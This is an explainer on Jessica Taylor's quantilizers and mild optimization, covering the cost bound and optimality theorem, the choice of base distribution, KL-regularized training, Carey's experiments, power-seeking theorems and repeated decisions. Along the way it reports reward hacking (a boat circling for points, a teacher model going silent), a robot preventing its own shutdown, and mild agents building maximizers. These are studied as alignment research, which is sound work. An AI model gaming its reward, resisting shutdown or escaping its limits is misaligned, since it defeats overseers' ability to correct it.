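# Jessica Taylor's quantilizers and the later verdicts on mild optimization

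## What a quantilizer is and what Taylor proved

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks an action at random from those it ranks highest, say the best 10%. Its designers supply a probability distribution over actions that they trust to be safe on average, and the agent ranks those actions by how well each should serve its goal. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. She first posted about it on 28 September 2015, according to *Quantilization*, a topic page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the later debate took place. The paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", followed that November, and Taylor presented it in 2016 at a workshop of a major AI research conference, AAAI.

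### The trouble with maximizing

Theorists usually model an ideal agent as a maximizer, which takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But people have to write the utility function, and what they write is a proxy utility that leaves out some of what they care about. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"*, the announcement of Taylor's paper, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market. If the proxy utility counts only winnings, the agent has no reason to prefer a profit that leaves the market intact to a slightly larger one that crashes it. The crash is a hidden cost, a harm that the proxy utility doesn't count.

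Small versions of this happen in practice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Researchers also evolved simulated creatures to walk fast, but the creatures grew large legs and fell over, which briefly produced a high velocity.

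Harder optimization tends to make the gap worse. In the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. Those other variables may include something people value. Giving the agent a modest goal does not solve the problem. An agent told to make just 1,000 paperclips could spend all its resources making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted.

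### Mild optimization

Taylor's design is one of several that make the agent rely less on a flawed utility function, rather than replacing it with a better one. This approach is called mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for extreme solutions.

*Mild optimization*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of asking a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, but a maximizer may keep going. Even if its utility is capped at 1 when at least one car is pink and is 0 otherwise, its effort isn't capped, because nothing it does makes success certain. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and turning all reachable matter into pink cars might raise the chance slightly further.

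Mildness also differs from having a low impact on the world. An agent penalized for side effects might still optimize hard to bring the measured side effects to zero, and would then exploit any flaw in the measure. Taylor et al. imagine such an agent using all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it at work.

Crude forms of mild optimization are common. Programmers limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, and engineers stop training a model early to avoid overfitting. Taylor et al. count both as precedents, and add that many AI systems of the time optimized mildly only because their capabilities were limited.

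The best-known general proposal before Taylor's was the satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested it for AI, borrowing the idea from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. The threshold excludes poor plans but not extreme ones. If a satisficer is asked to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan would pass. Taylor's base distribution adds information about which plans are ordinary, which a satisficer lacks.

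### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a proxy utility, a base distribution γ (gamma) and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to perform it.

1. It estimates the expected proxy utility of every action.
2. It sorts the actions from best to worst.
3. It goes down the list, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, and stops when the total reaches q.
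4. It draws one action at random from those above the line, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. If the last action straddles the line, only the part above it counts.

Suppose a trading agent has four trades to choose from, and γ records how often a careful human trader picks each.

| Trade | Probability under γ | Expected profit | Probability for a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
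| B | 0.15 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Trades A and B each make up half of the top tenth, so the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. Its expected profit is 8, compared with an average of 2.8 for the human trader and 10 for a maximizer, which always makes trade A.

Changing q moves the agent between imitation and maximizing. At q = 1 it samples from γ and behaves like the human trader. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best action to which γ gives any probability. It never takes an action that γ never takes, so even with a tiny q it is not quite an unrestricted maximizer.

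MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and illustrates it with a system whose task is to cure cancer. A careless proxy utility might assign a high score to a plan that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. If that plan is very improbable under γ, a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to adopt it.

### The cost bound

Taylor's first result bounds the harm that the selection step can add. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action a, in the same units as the proxy utility. The argument requires only that c is never negative, so c can be unknown.

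Write Q(a) for the probability that a q-quantilizer takes action a. For an action wholly above the line, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q, because the quantilizer takes a slice with total probability q and scales it up to 1. Below the line Q(a) is zero, and an action that straddles the line gets something in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Now multiply both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all actions:

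Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of sampling from γ. The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of γ, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

An example with a rare disaster shows how a quantilizer differs from a maximizer. Suppose one action has a probability of one in a million under γ and a hidden cost of 1,000,000, while every other action has no hidden cost. Sampling from γ has an expected hidden cost of 1. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the action with a probability of at most one in 100,000, so its expected cost is at most 10. The expected cost is exactly 10 if the action falls entirely within the top tenth, and zero if it ranks below the top tenth. If the action has the highest proxy utility, a maximizer always takes it,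 at a cost of 1,000,000.

The bound weakens as q shrinks. With q at one in ten thousand, it allows an expected cost of 10,000, and with q at one in a million, it allows the full 1,000,000. It also limits expected cost only relative to that of γ, so it gives little protection if γ was dangerous to begin with.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a MIRI overview of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, explains the same reasoning with apples. Someone who draws at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple will very likely get a sound one. Someone who selects as hard as possible for some feature may end up choosing only among bad apples. A quantilizer selects only a little, so it stays close enough to the random draw to keep most of its safety, without having to judge which individual apples are sound.

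### Why no other rule does better

If usefulness does not matter, sampling from γ is enough to satisfy the cost bound. Taylor's second result, the optimality theorem, is that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

If a strategy's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every cost function, then no action a can have a probability above γ(a)/q under that strategy. To prove this, suppose a strategy gives some action a higher probability than that. Take the cost function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to every other. The expected cost is then just the probability of the action, so the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of γ, which breaks the bound.

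The remaining problem is to maximize average utility when each action has a cap on its probability and the probabilities must add up to 1. A q-quantilizer solves it by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left.

The theorem matters because simpler ways to combine caution with ambition may not offer the same guarantee. Suppose an agent imitates a human 99% of the time and maximizes the other 1%. If the maximizing action has a probability of one in a million under γ, this agent is about 10,000 times as likely to take it, so any hidden cost of that action adds about 10,000 times as much to the expected cost. A 0.01-quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under γ.

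Carey makes a related point about machine-learning methods that add a reward for imitating demonstrations to a reward for the task and then pick the action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, each individual action has probability zero under γ, so a rule that always picks one action has no cap on its losses. Carey objects to using these methods when the task reward may be wrong, though they can work well when it is right.

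Both of Taylor's results depend on considering every possible hidden cost that is low on average under γ. The quantilizer is optimal for a designer who knows nothing else about the cost. A designer who knew more, for instance that only trades above a certain size can crash a market, could forbid those trades and optimize freely among the rest.

### The reading as a game against an adversary

In January 2016 Taylor published a second account of the same mathematics, starting from Goodhart's law. Named for the economist Charles Goodhart, the law holds that a proxy for what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the proxy. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The one that concerns quantilizers is "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization leads the agent to actions outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal, and the two behave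 quite differently there. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, because typical actions stay within the range where the proxy works.

Taylor models an action's true utility as its proxy utility minus a hidden cost. The designer knows only that this cost averages at most k under γ. The agent commits to a distribution over actions, and an adversary then chooses the hidden costs, within that limit, to hurt the agent as much as possible. The problem is to find the distribution with the highest expected true utility in this worst case.

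The adversary does the most harm by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to γ. The rarer an action is under γ, the larger the cost the adversary can put on it within the budget. If trade A has a probability of 0.05, for example, a cost of 20k on that trade alone uses up the whole budget. To limit the harm, the agent has to keep the ratio of its own probability to γ's low for every action, and capping that ratio leads back to a quantilizer. Taylor's solution is to use a q-quantilizer, for some value of q, and to act only if the guaranteed result is better than doing nothing.

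In Carey's restatement, the guarantee for a hidden term that can only do harm is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility minus k/q. For the four trades above, with two different values of k, it comes to this:

| q | Expected profit | Guarantee if k = 0.5 | Guarantee if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.58 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 4.5 | 6.95 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |

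If the human trader's habits have an average hidden cost of 0.5, the cautious choice is q = 0.2. If the average is only 0.01, the agent can make trade A every time, because a safer base distribution allows stronger optimization.

The table also shows why q is hard to set in practice. The operators can see profit improve all the way down the table, but the guarantee depends on k, which they can only estimate. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization a risky approach because adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

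The adversary that picks the hidden costs represents the effect of a strong search, not malice in nature. A maximizer that searches an enormous number of plans will tend to return the ones whose proxy utility is most inflated, which a designer would find hard to tell from sabotage. According to Arbital, the adversary can assign the largest costs to whatever is ordinarily very improbable, so a quantilizer spreads its chances over a range of good outcomes and avoids steering the future into one narrow target, even a very attractive one. This caution is a drawback when the outcome people want is itself improbable.

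### Targeted impact, and the limits Taylor stated

The cost bound applies to every kind of effect an action might have, which seems likely to produce an agent that never does much. Taylor's answer is "targeted impact", in which the designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. The designer of the cancer system might want its effects on other illnesses to stay close to those of ordinary medical research, while leaving it free to have a very large effect on cancer. The hope is to gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional share of the cost. This depends on the designer choosing the domain correctly, because a harm outside it is again a hidden cost with no limit.

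MIRI conceded in its announcement that quantilization was not a complete solution and depended strongly on the choice of γ. Taylor had also shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row, since the factor 1/q can apply again at each decision.

Another limitation is that the bound covers gross harm, which is already huge for ordinary actions whose consequences could be enormous in either direction. A person who leaves home five minutes late changes the traffic slightly, and through a long chain of accidents the delay may end up doing great good or great harm. The person cannot tell which, and on average the two cancel, but a powerful predictor might be able to tell. Suppose the expected harm under γ is 1,000 and the expected benefit is also 1,000, so that sampling from γ nets zero on average. A 0.1-quantilizer may cause up to 10,000 of expected harm under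 the bound, and no theorem guarantees that the benefit will grow to match, because the quantilizer ranks actions by a proxy utility that may not reflect the benefit.

### The 2016 agenda and what became of it

The idea soon became part of MIRI's official plans. MIRI's *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (July 2016) announced a research agenda that Taylor had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The agenda listed eight open problems. Mild optimization was seventh, after measuring an agent's impact and before removing its incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources. MIRI intended to spend about half of its research time on the eight problems.

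Taylor, who was to lead the team, used a sandwich-making robot to explain the problem in a talk that MIRI later posted as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. If the robot walks over and makes a sandwich, it might succeed 99.9% of the time. It could raise that to 99.9999% by making sure that no human can switch it off. A mildly optimizing robot would accept the 99.9% plan and not search for a better one.

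In the agenda, Taylor et al. treat quantilizers as a promising start. The main difficulty they see is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% still solves the task. They propose extending the framework to cases where such a distribution is hard to specify. They also suggest an experiment in which researchers build games in the style of old Atari titles, leave exploitable glitches in them, and look for agents that score well without using the glitches.

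Little of this happened under the agenda's name. In 2017 Taylor published a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the agenda's acronym). Progress had been slow, and she thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. Her most concrete work had been on another of the eight problems, how a system can detect that its training data leave a case ambiguous, and in hindsight she thought it looked like a dead end. She had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but without the strong intuition that they could be solved that had guided MIRI's more successful work on the theory of reasoning. Several also lacked a clear mathematical criterion for a solution. Although she was officially the lead, she had spent most of the period on other things, and she believed this had mostly been the right decision.

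Taylor's judgement is about the agenda as a whole, and she does not discuss quantilizers in the post. The theorems about quantilizers came before the agenda and do not depend on how it turned out.

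## The trusted distribution and the hidden costs it must cover

The cost bound limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to its base distribution γ, so a designer who wants an absolute limit must know how much hidden cost γ carries. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives a procedure for choosing q. The designer estimates the trusted distribution's average error, chooses a tolerable level of risk, and divides the error by the tolerance. With an average error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the agent may sample from the top 1%. If the true average error is 0.1, the same agent may run ten times the risk its designer accepted. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the error and where to get a trusted distribution. The usual candidates are records of what people did, models trained to imitate people, and neutral defaults such as a uniform distribution.

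### Records of human actions

In Carey's version of the design, the agent ranks human demonstrations by proxy reward and imitates only the highest-ranked ones. This assumes that when people leave something out of the written goal, their demonstrations still show the missing behaviour. For example, a driving instructor who never mentions pedestrians must still avoid hitting them when demonstrating.

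A record is only a sample from γ, so it gives little information about rare disasters. In the earlier example, an action has a probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of 1,000,000. A record of 3,835 actions, as many as the demonstrations in Carey's largest set, has less than a 0.4% chance of including it. A designer who estimates the average hidden cost from that record will almost certainly get zero, when the true figure is 1. An agent that only replayed recorded actions would be safe from this disaster. But an agent in a new situation has nothing to replay, so it needs a model that generalizes from the record.

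### Models that imitate people

If such a model is very accurate, it may predict with near certainty that this person, in this situation, will do one particular thing, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to select from. A less accurate model spreads its predictions over more actions, but the spread comes from the model's mistakes and not from the range of things a sensible person might do.

Suppose the model assigns 98% probability to the person's usual action and divides the other 2% among actions with higher proxy utility. A 0.1-quantilizer still takes the usual action 80% of the time. If the model assigns the usual action 99.9%, the quantilizer takes it 99% of the time. To avoid the usual action, the designer would have to reduce q to about one in a thousand, and the agent would then choose only among actions whose assigned probability may be entirely model error.

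The near certainty may come from fixing every detail of the situation. People pass over many plans because they never thought of them, not because they judged them bad. A designer could ask the model what the person would do under many small variations, such as with the options in a different order, in a slightly warmer room, or just after thinking of a random word. Together the answers would form a distribution with real spread. But some variations would spoil the decision, as changing the room temperature would for a choice about whether to wear a jacket. The designer would have to pick suitable variations for each kind of task, so the distribution would no longer rest on the person's judgement alone. The person could also randomize deliberately, but it is unclear how anyone would randomize over good plans without first thinking of them.

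### Why a good imitator can be an unsafe reference

Even tiny errors in an imitator can matter once an agent searches for them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers who train language models this way often penalize the agent for straying from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer watching the agent could expect to gather that it, and not the base model, was acting.

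Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related. A q-quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so its divergence from γ is at most log(1/q).

Training mostly pushes an imitator to give reasonable probability to the things people do, and much more weakly discourages it from giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose a person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator is still almost perfect by the usual measure. But if that action has the highest proxy utility, a 0.001-quantilizer takes it every time. The quantilizer's expected cost is still bounded relative to the imitator's, but not relative to the person's.

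The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and favours those with short programs. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and choose some kind of event that has never yet happened.
2. Build a variant that agrees with the hypothesis until the event occurs, and afterwards follows a plan that scores almost as high as possible on the proxy.
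3. The data so far fit both equally well, because the event has not happened.
4. The variant's program is longer only by what it takes to describe the event, the proxy utility and one number that fixes the target score, plus a small constant. Call the extra length Δ bits.
5. The imitator therefore gives the variant at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

Across all hypotheses, the imitator assigns a total probability of about 2^(−Δ) to a near-maximizer, however careful the person was. If Δ were 20, that would be about one in a million. The same argument applies to a quantilizer that chooses among whole plans. Once q falls to 2^(−Δ), always choosing the near-maximizing plan stays within the cap of 1/q, so by Taylor's optimality theorem the quantilizer must score at least as well on the proxy as that plan does.

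More data helps, but extremely slowly. As the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened also grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. In each conversation, the agent could diverge from the base model by up to a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). They analysed three trained agents at each limit, after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

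With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but after that the base model itself gave more silence a high probability, because silence had become the pattern of the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent throughout, but it still used almost its whole budget moving towards silence. When conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

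Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. The agent's behavior had therefore probably moved further from that of real people than from that of the base model, which imitates them. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

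The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues expect high-scoring plans to be simple in general, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The only harm in the experiment was bad teaching, and the theorem assumes an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. Still, the result shows that a seemingly tight budget can permit behaviour that people would hardly ever engage in.

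Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the set includes the correct hypothesis, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so a quantilizer's cap would again hold relative to the person. Requests for help become rare over time. But Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator, and they were reluctant to endorse a group of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

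### Uniform and other default distributions

A designer who distrusts models of people could instead give every option equal probability. The result then depends heavily on what the options are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, distinguish choosing a random final outcome from acting at random at every step, and compare this to driving to a random destination versus turning the steering wheel at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly separates policies from outcomes in a toy model, which assumes that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. That seems reasonable, since random behaviour usually achieves little, while most conceivable states of the world would not suit people at all.

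Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizing over a uniform distribution of outcomes tends to produce power-seeking, which means moving to states from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a 0.5-quantilizer over the uniform distribution takes the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible assignments, and in those the agent probably dies. In the other four, the best outcome is the cherry or the apple, both of which require staying alive, so the agent probably survives.

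The general theorem extends this count to cases where one set of outcomes contains n copies of another. At least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem covers maximizers, satisficers and even agents that minimize utility, so mildness alone does not remove the tendency to favour the larger set.

The theorem does not show that a quantilizer with a human base distribution would seek power, because the proof depends on treating outcomes symmetrically and people don't treat them that way. If people take power-seeking actions one time in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer takes them at most one time in a hundred, whatever its goal. "Most goals" also means most rearrangements of the utilities, including many that nobody would give to an agent.

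Some default distributions build in more knowledge. A designer could give each action more weight the less it would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Disruptive actions would then be rare under γ, and the designer would need no model of people. The same measure of impact could instead be a penalty in the agent's reward, but a quantilizer has the possible advantage that its internal search is also mild. Any flaw in the measure would weaken either safeguard.

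Demski has also considered letting AI systems propose the distribution. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply an initial distribution over question-answering systems and a way to score them. A quantilizer selects systems from it, and those systems propose the distribution and scoring method for the next round. Demski came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. For every candidate system that fits the human feedback well and has the intended values, there may be many that fit it poorly and have wrong but equally coherent values. Dangerous systems would then be more common than good ones. If 1% of candidates are dangerous and the search needs a q of 0.001 to find a capable system, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 divided by 0.001, or 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The initial distribution would therefore have to exclude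 most dangerous systems before the quantilizer began.

One possible repair is to sample only small changes to a system that people already trust. Catastrophic changes would then need to be rare only among systems close to that one. But a designer would need a measure of closeness under which nearby systems are safe, and a system that differs from the trusted one in a single answer might still cause a catastrophe later.

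### Which hidden effects the guarantee survives

Taylor assumed that hidden effects can only do harm. If they can also do good, even a well-chosen γ is not enough. Carey allowed for hidden benefits and worked out which strategy then has the best guaranteed result. In the table, k is again the largest average hidden cost the demonstrations may have.

| Possible hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed result |
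|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, benefit of at most b | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected proxy utility − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harm of at most h, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating | Highest proxy utility − h, or average proxy utility under γ − k |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating | Average proxy utility under γ − k |

The four trades from the earlier example have profits of 10, 6, 3 and 1 and probabilities under γ of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. With k at 0.5 and no hidden benefits, the best choice was q = 0.2, which guaranteed 4.5. If a trade may also carry a hidden benefit of up to 1, the best choice becomes q = 0.5 and the guarantee drops to 2.6, because the selection may discard trades whose hidden benefits were offsetting the harm from other trades in the average.

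If no trade can do more than 3 units of hidden harm but hidden benefits have no limit, a maximizer is guaranteed at least 7, an imitator 2.3 and a 0.2-quantilizer only 4. The average under γ no longer protects the quantilizer, because huge benefits on the trades it discards could offset harm on every trade it keeps. If the limit on harm is 9 instead of 3, the maximizer's guarantee falls to 1 and imitation becomes the better choice.

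If hidden costs and benefits have no limit, any departure from γ can be disastrous. Suppose the most common trade has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the rarest has a hidden cost of 10,000. Under γ, the two cancel exactly on average. A 0.1-quantilizer never makes the most common trade and makes the rarest half the time, so it loses 5,000 on average. With larger hidden effects, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

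Carey thought this last case was the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because even leaving home late may have enormous long-run effects, good or bad. Imitation would at least remain safe in theory, which Carey took as a reason to pursue projects that reproduce human reasoning, such as brain emulation. However, these projects would mainly speed up thinking rather than improve it.

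Taylor's assumption may still be reasonable for narrower tasks. Carey's conditions are that a result only somewhat better than a person's is enough, that the goal or the demonstrations capture everything important, and that the agent does not make large unseen benefits rarer. There must also be actions that are fairly common and much better than average, or imitation would do just as well. The worry about lost benefits is partly answered by people's ability to switch the agent off and correct its goal, but this works only for losses that they notice in time and can reverse.

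### When the whole top fraction is bad

A quantilizer's guarantee covers the worst case, but its usual performance depends on how proxy utility and hidden cost are related. In a favourable case, most actions are mediocre and harmless, a smaller group has higher proxy utility and is still harmless, and only a very small group with the highest proxy utility has a large hidden cost. A quantilizer then does well if the top fraction q of actions, from which it samples, comes mostly from the middle group. If q is too large, it usually picks a mediocre action, and if q is too small, it picks only harmful ones.

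In the worst case, high proxy utility always comes with high hidden cost. The whole top fraction is then harmful, and because the problem lies in the proxy, no choice of q gives both high proxy utility and safety. This is consistent with the cost bound, since the whole top tenth can be harmful only if at least a tenth of γ is harmful, which careful people could probably avoid. At q = 0.0001, one harmful action in ten thousand is enough to make the whole top fraction harmful.

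A different selection rule would let the agent choose among all actions whose proxy utility is within a few percent of the maximum. The agent would pick fewer mediocre actions, but it would be more likely to keep only harmful ones. Another approach is to ensure that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. If the task is to make one paperclip, the designer can cap the utility at one paperclip and leave suitable metal and tools within reach. Many similar safe plans probably exist, so the top fraction should contain plenty of them. This approach relies on people correctly predicting that the obvious plan is safe.

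### Carey's experiments

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games in which the proxy reward differs from the true one. Small neural networks learned to copy human play in the first two games, and a larger network did so in the third. Quantilizers learned from only the top fraction of the demonstrations, while an imitator learned from all of them. Carey also trained a reinforcement learner to maximize the proxy.

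| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True aim | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | High score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

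Carey plotted results for quantilizers with q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, averaged over five training runs. In all three games the reinforcement learner earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper the 0.01-quantilizer was also clearly better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q were not much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

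Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the theory's guarantee, because its hidden reward was a penalty for trapping the ball and could never be positive. The clear success came in Hopper, whose hidden reward had no such limit. Hopper's demonstrations with the most forward lean also tended to be better runs, so selecting by the proxy selected good examples.

The poor result in Video Pinball is weak evidence against the theorem, because a worst-case guarantee does not imply the best average result and the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers. The proxy reward should rise as q falls. It did in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the networks there had apparently failed to reproduce the selection. The top 1% of 380 demonstrations is fewer than four games, which is very little for a deep network to learn from.

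## Repeated decisions, successors and self-modification

The cost bound covers a single random choice, but a working agent chooses repeatedly. Its later choices may include rewriting its own program or building other agents, and either could end the quantilizing.

### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes a new choice on each of 20 days. Each day, it can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it is under γ. A sequence of 20 actions can therefore become up to 10^20 times as likely, and the expected hidden cost can grow by the same factor.

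A simple case reaches this limit. Each day, a careful human trader has a one-in-ten chance of making a large purchase of one company's shares, and large purchases have the highest expected profit. Twenty large purchases in a row would corner the market and crash it. The human has a 10^(−20) chance of making twenty in a row, but the quantilizer is certain to, because large purchases make up exactly the top tenth of each day's options.

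The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation it may meet. If it ranks 20-day policies and samples from the top tenth, the factor stays at 10, so the probability of a crash is at most 10^(−19). It can still draw its actions one day at a time if it draws each from the distribution over whole policies, given what it has already done.

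This safety reduces performance. If profit rises with the number of large purchases, the top tenth of the human's 20-day sequences contain about 4.6 of them on average, compared with 2 for the human overall and 20 for the agent that chooses afresh each day. For that agent to keep the total factor at 10, q must be about 0.89 each day, and it then averages only 2.2 large purchases.

Repetition is much less dangerous when the total hidden cost is the sum of the daily costs, as in the series of independent games Taylor examined. If each day's cost depends only on that day's action, each day's expected cost is at most 10 times that of γ, so the expected total is also at most 10 times γ's total. The factor of 10^20 arises only when harm depends on a combination of actions.

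### Quantilal control

Many tasks fall between these extremes, because one day's action affects the next day's situation without making the whole history matter. Vanessa Kosoy (2018) extended quantilization to such tasks in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* and a companion post. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time with finitely many states and actions, and fixed probabilities for how each action changes the state.

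Each state has a known reward, which serves as the proxy, and an unknown nonnegative penalty. As in Taylor's game, an adversary assigns the penalties, and the designer knows only that their average under a reference policy, which plays the role of γ, is at most k. A policy is quantilal if it has the highest guaranteed reward, after penalties, against this adversary, and quantilal control means following such a policy.

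The adversary again does most harm by putting the whole penalty in one place, here the state whose share of the agent's time has grown most relative to the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore

expected reward − k × the largest value, over all states, of (agent's share of time ÷ reference policy's share of time).

Suppose a careful trader holds a very large position 1% of the time, and k is 0.5. If a policy spends 5% of its time in that state, and no other state's share grows by a larger factor, its average penalty could be as high as 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

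This ratio compares time spent in states, not the probabilities of action sequences, so it does not multiply at every step. To prevent the market crash, the designer would have to include the size of the agent's holding in the state description. A human almost never reaches an enormous holding, so the adversary could attach a huge penalty to it, and a quantilal policy would avoid it. The guarantee does not cover harm that depends on history that the state leaves out.

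An agent cannot divide its time among states at will, so a quantilal policy is not simply a sample from the top tenth of states. A trader, for example, has to buy shares before holding them. Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, there is one that depends only on the current state. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies, but they never need to randomize, whereas a quantilal policy may have to.

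Computing a quantilal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. The companion post showed this for approximations of any chosen accuracy, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* extended it to exact solutions. So quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting. The main restriction is that the agent must know the states and probabilities in advance. Kosoy planned to extend the method to agents that learn about their environment as they act, where some mistakes may be irreversible.

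### Delegating to a maximizer

A policy can also include building another agent, and a mild agent might build one that isn't mild. This is a familiar objection to satisficers, since building a maximizer is an effective way to pass a satisficer's threshold.

Arbital distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve of its own decision procedure, and reflectively stable if it would also choose to keep that procedure over the alternatives. A satisficer that wants a 0.95 chance of a pink car is consistent because another satisficer would meet the threshold, but it isn't stable because a maximizer would too.

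Optimization can also increase without anyone building a complete new agent. At many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked answer is as easy as taking a random good one. Limiting the agent's effort may not help. Arbital's example is a very capable person who is too lazy to do a job and builds an AI system to do it, because that takes less work.

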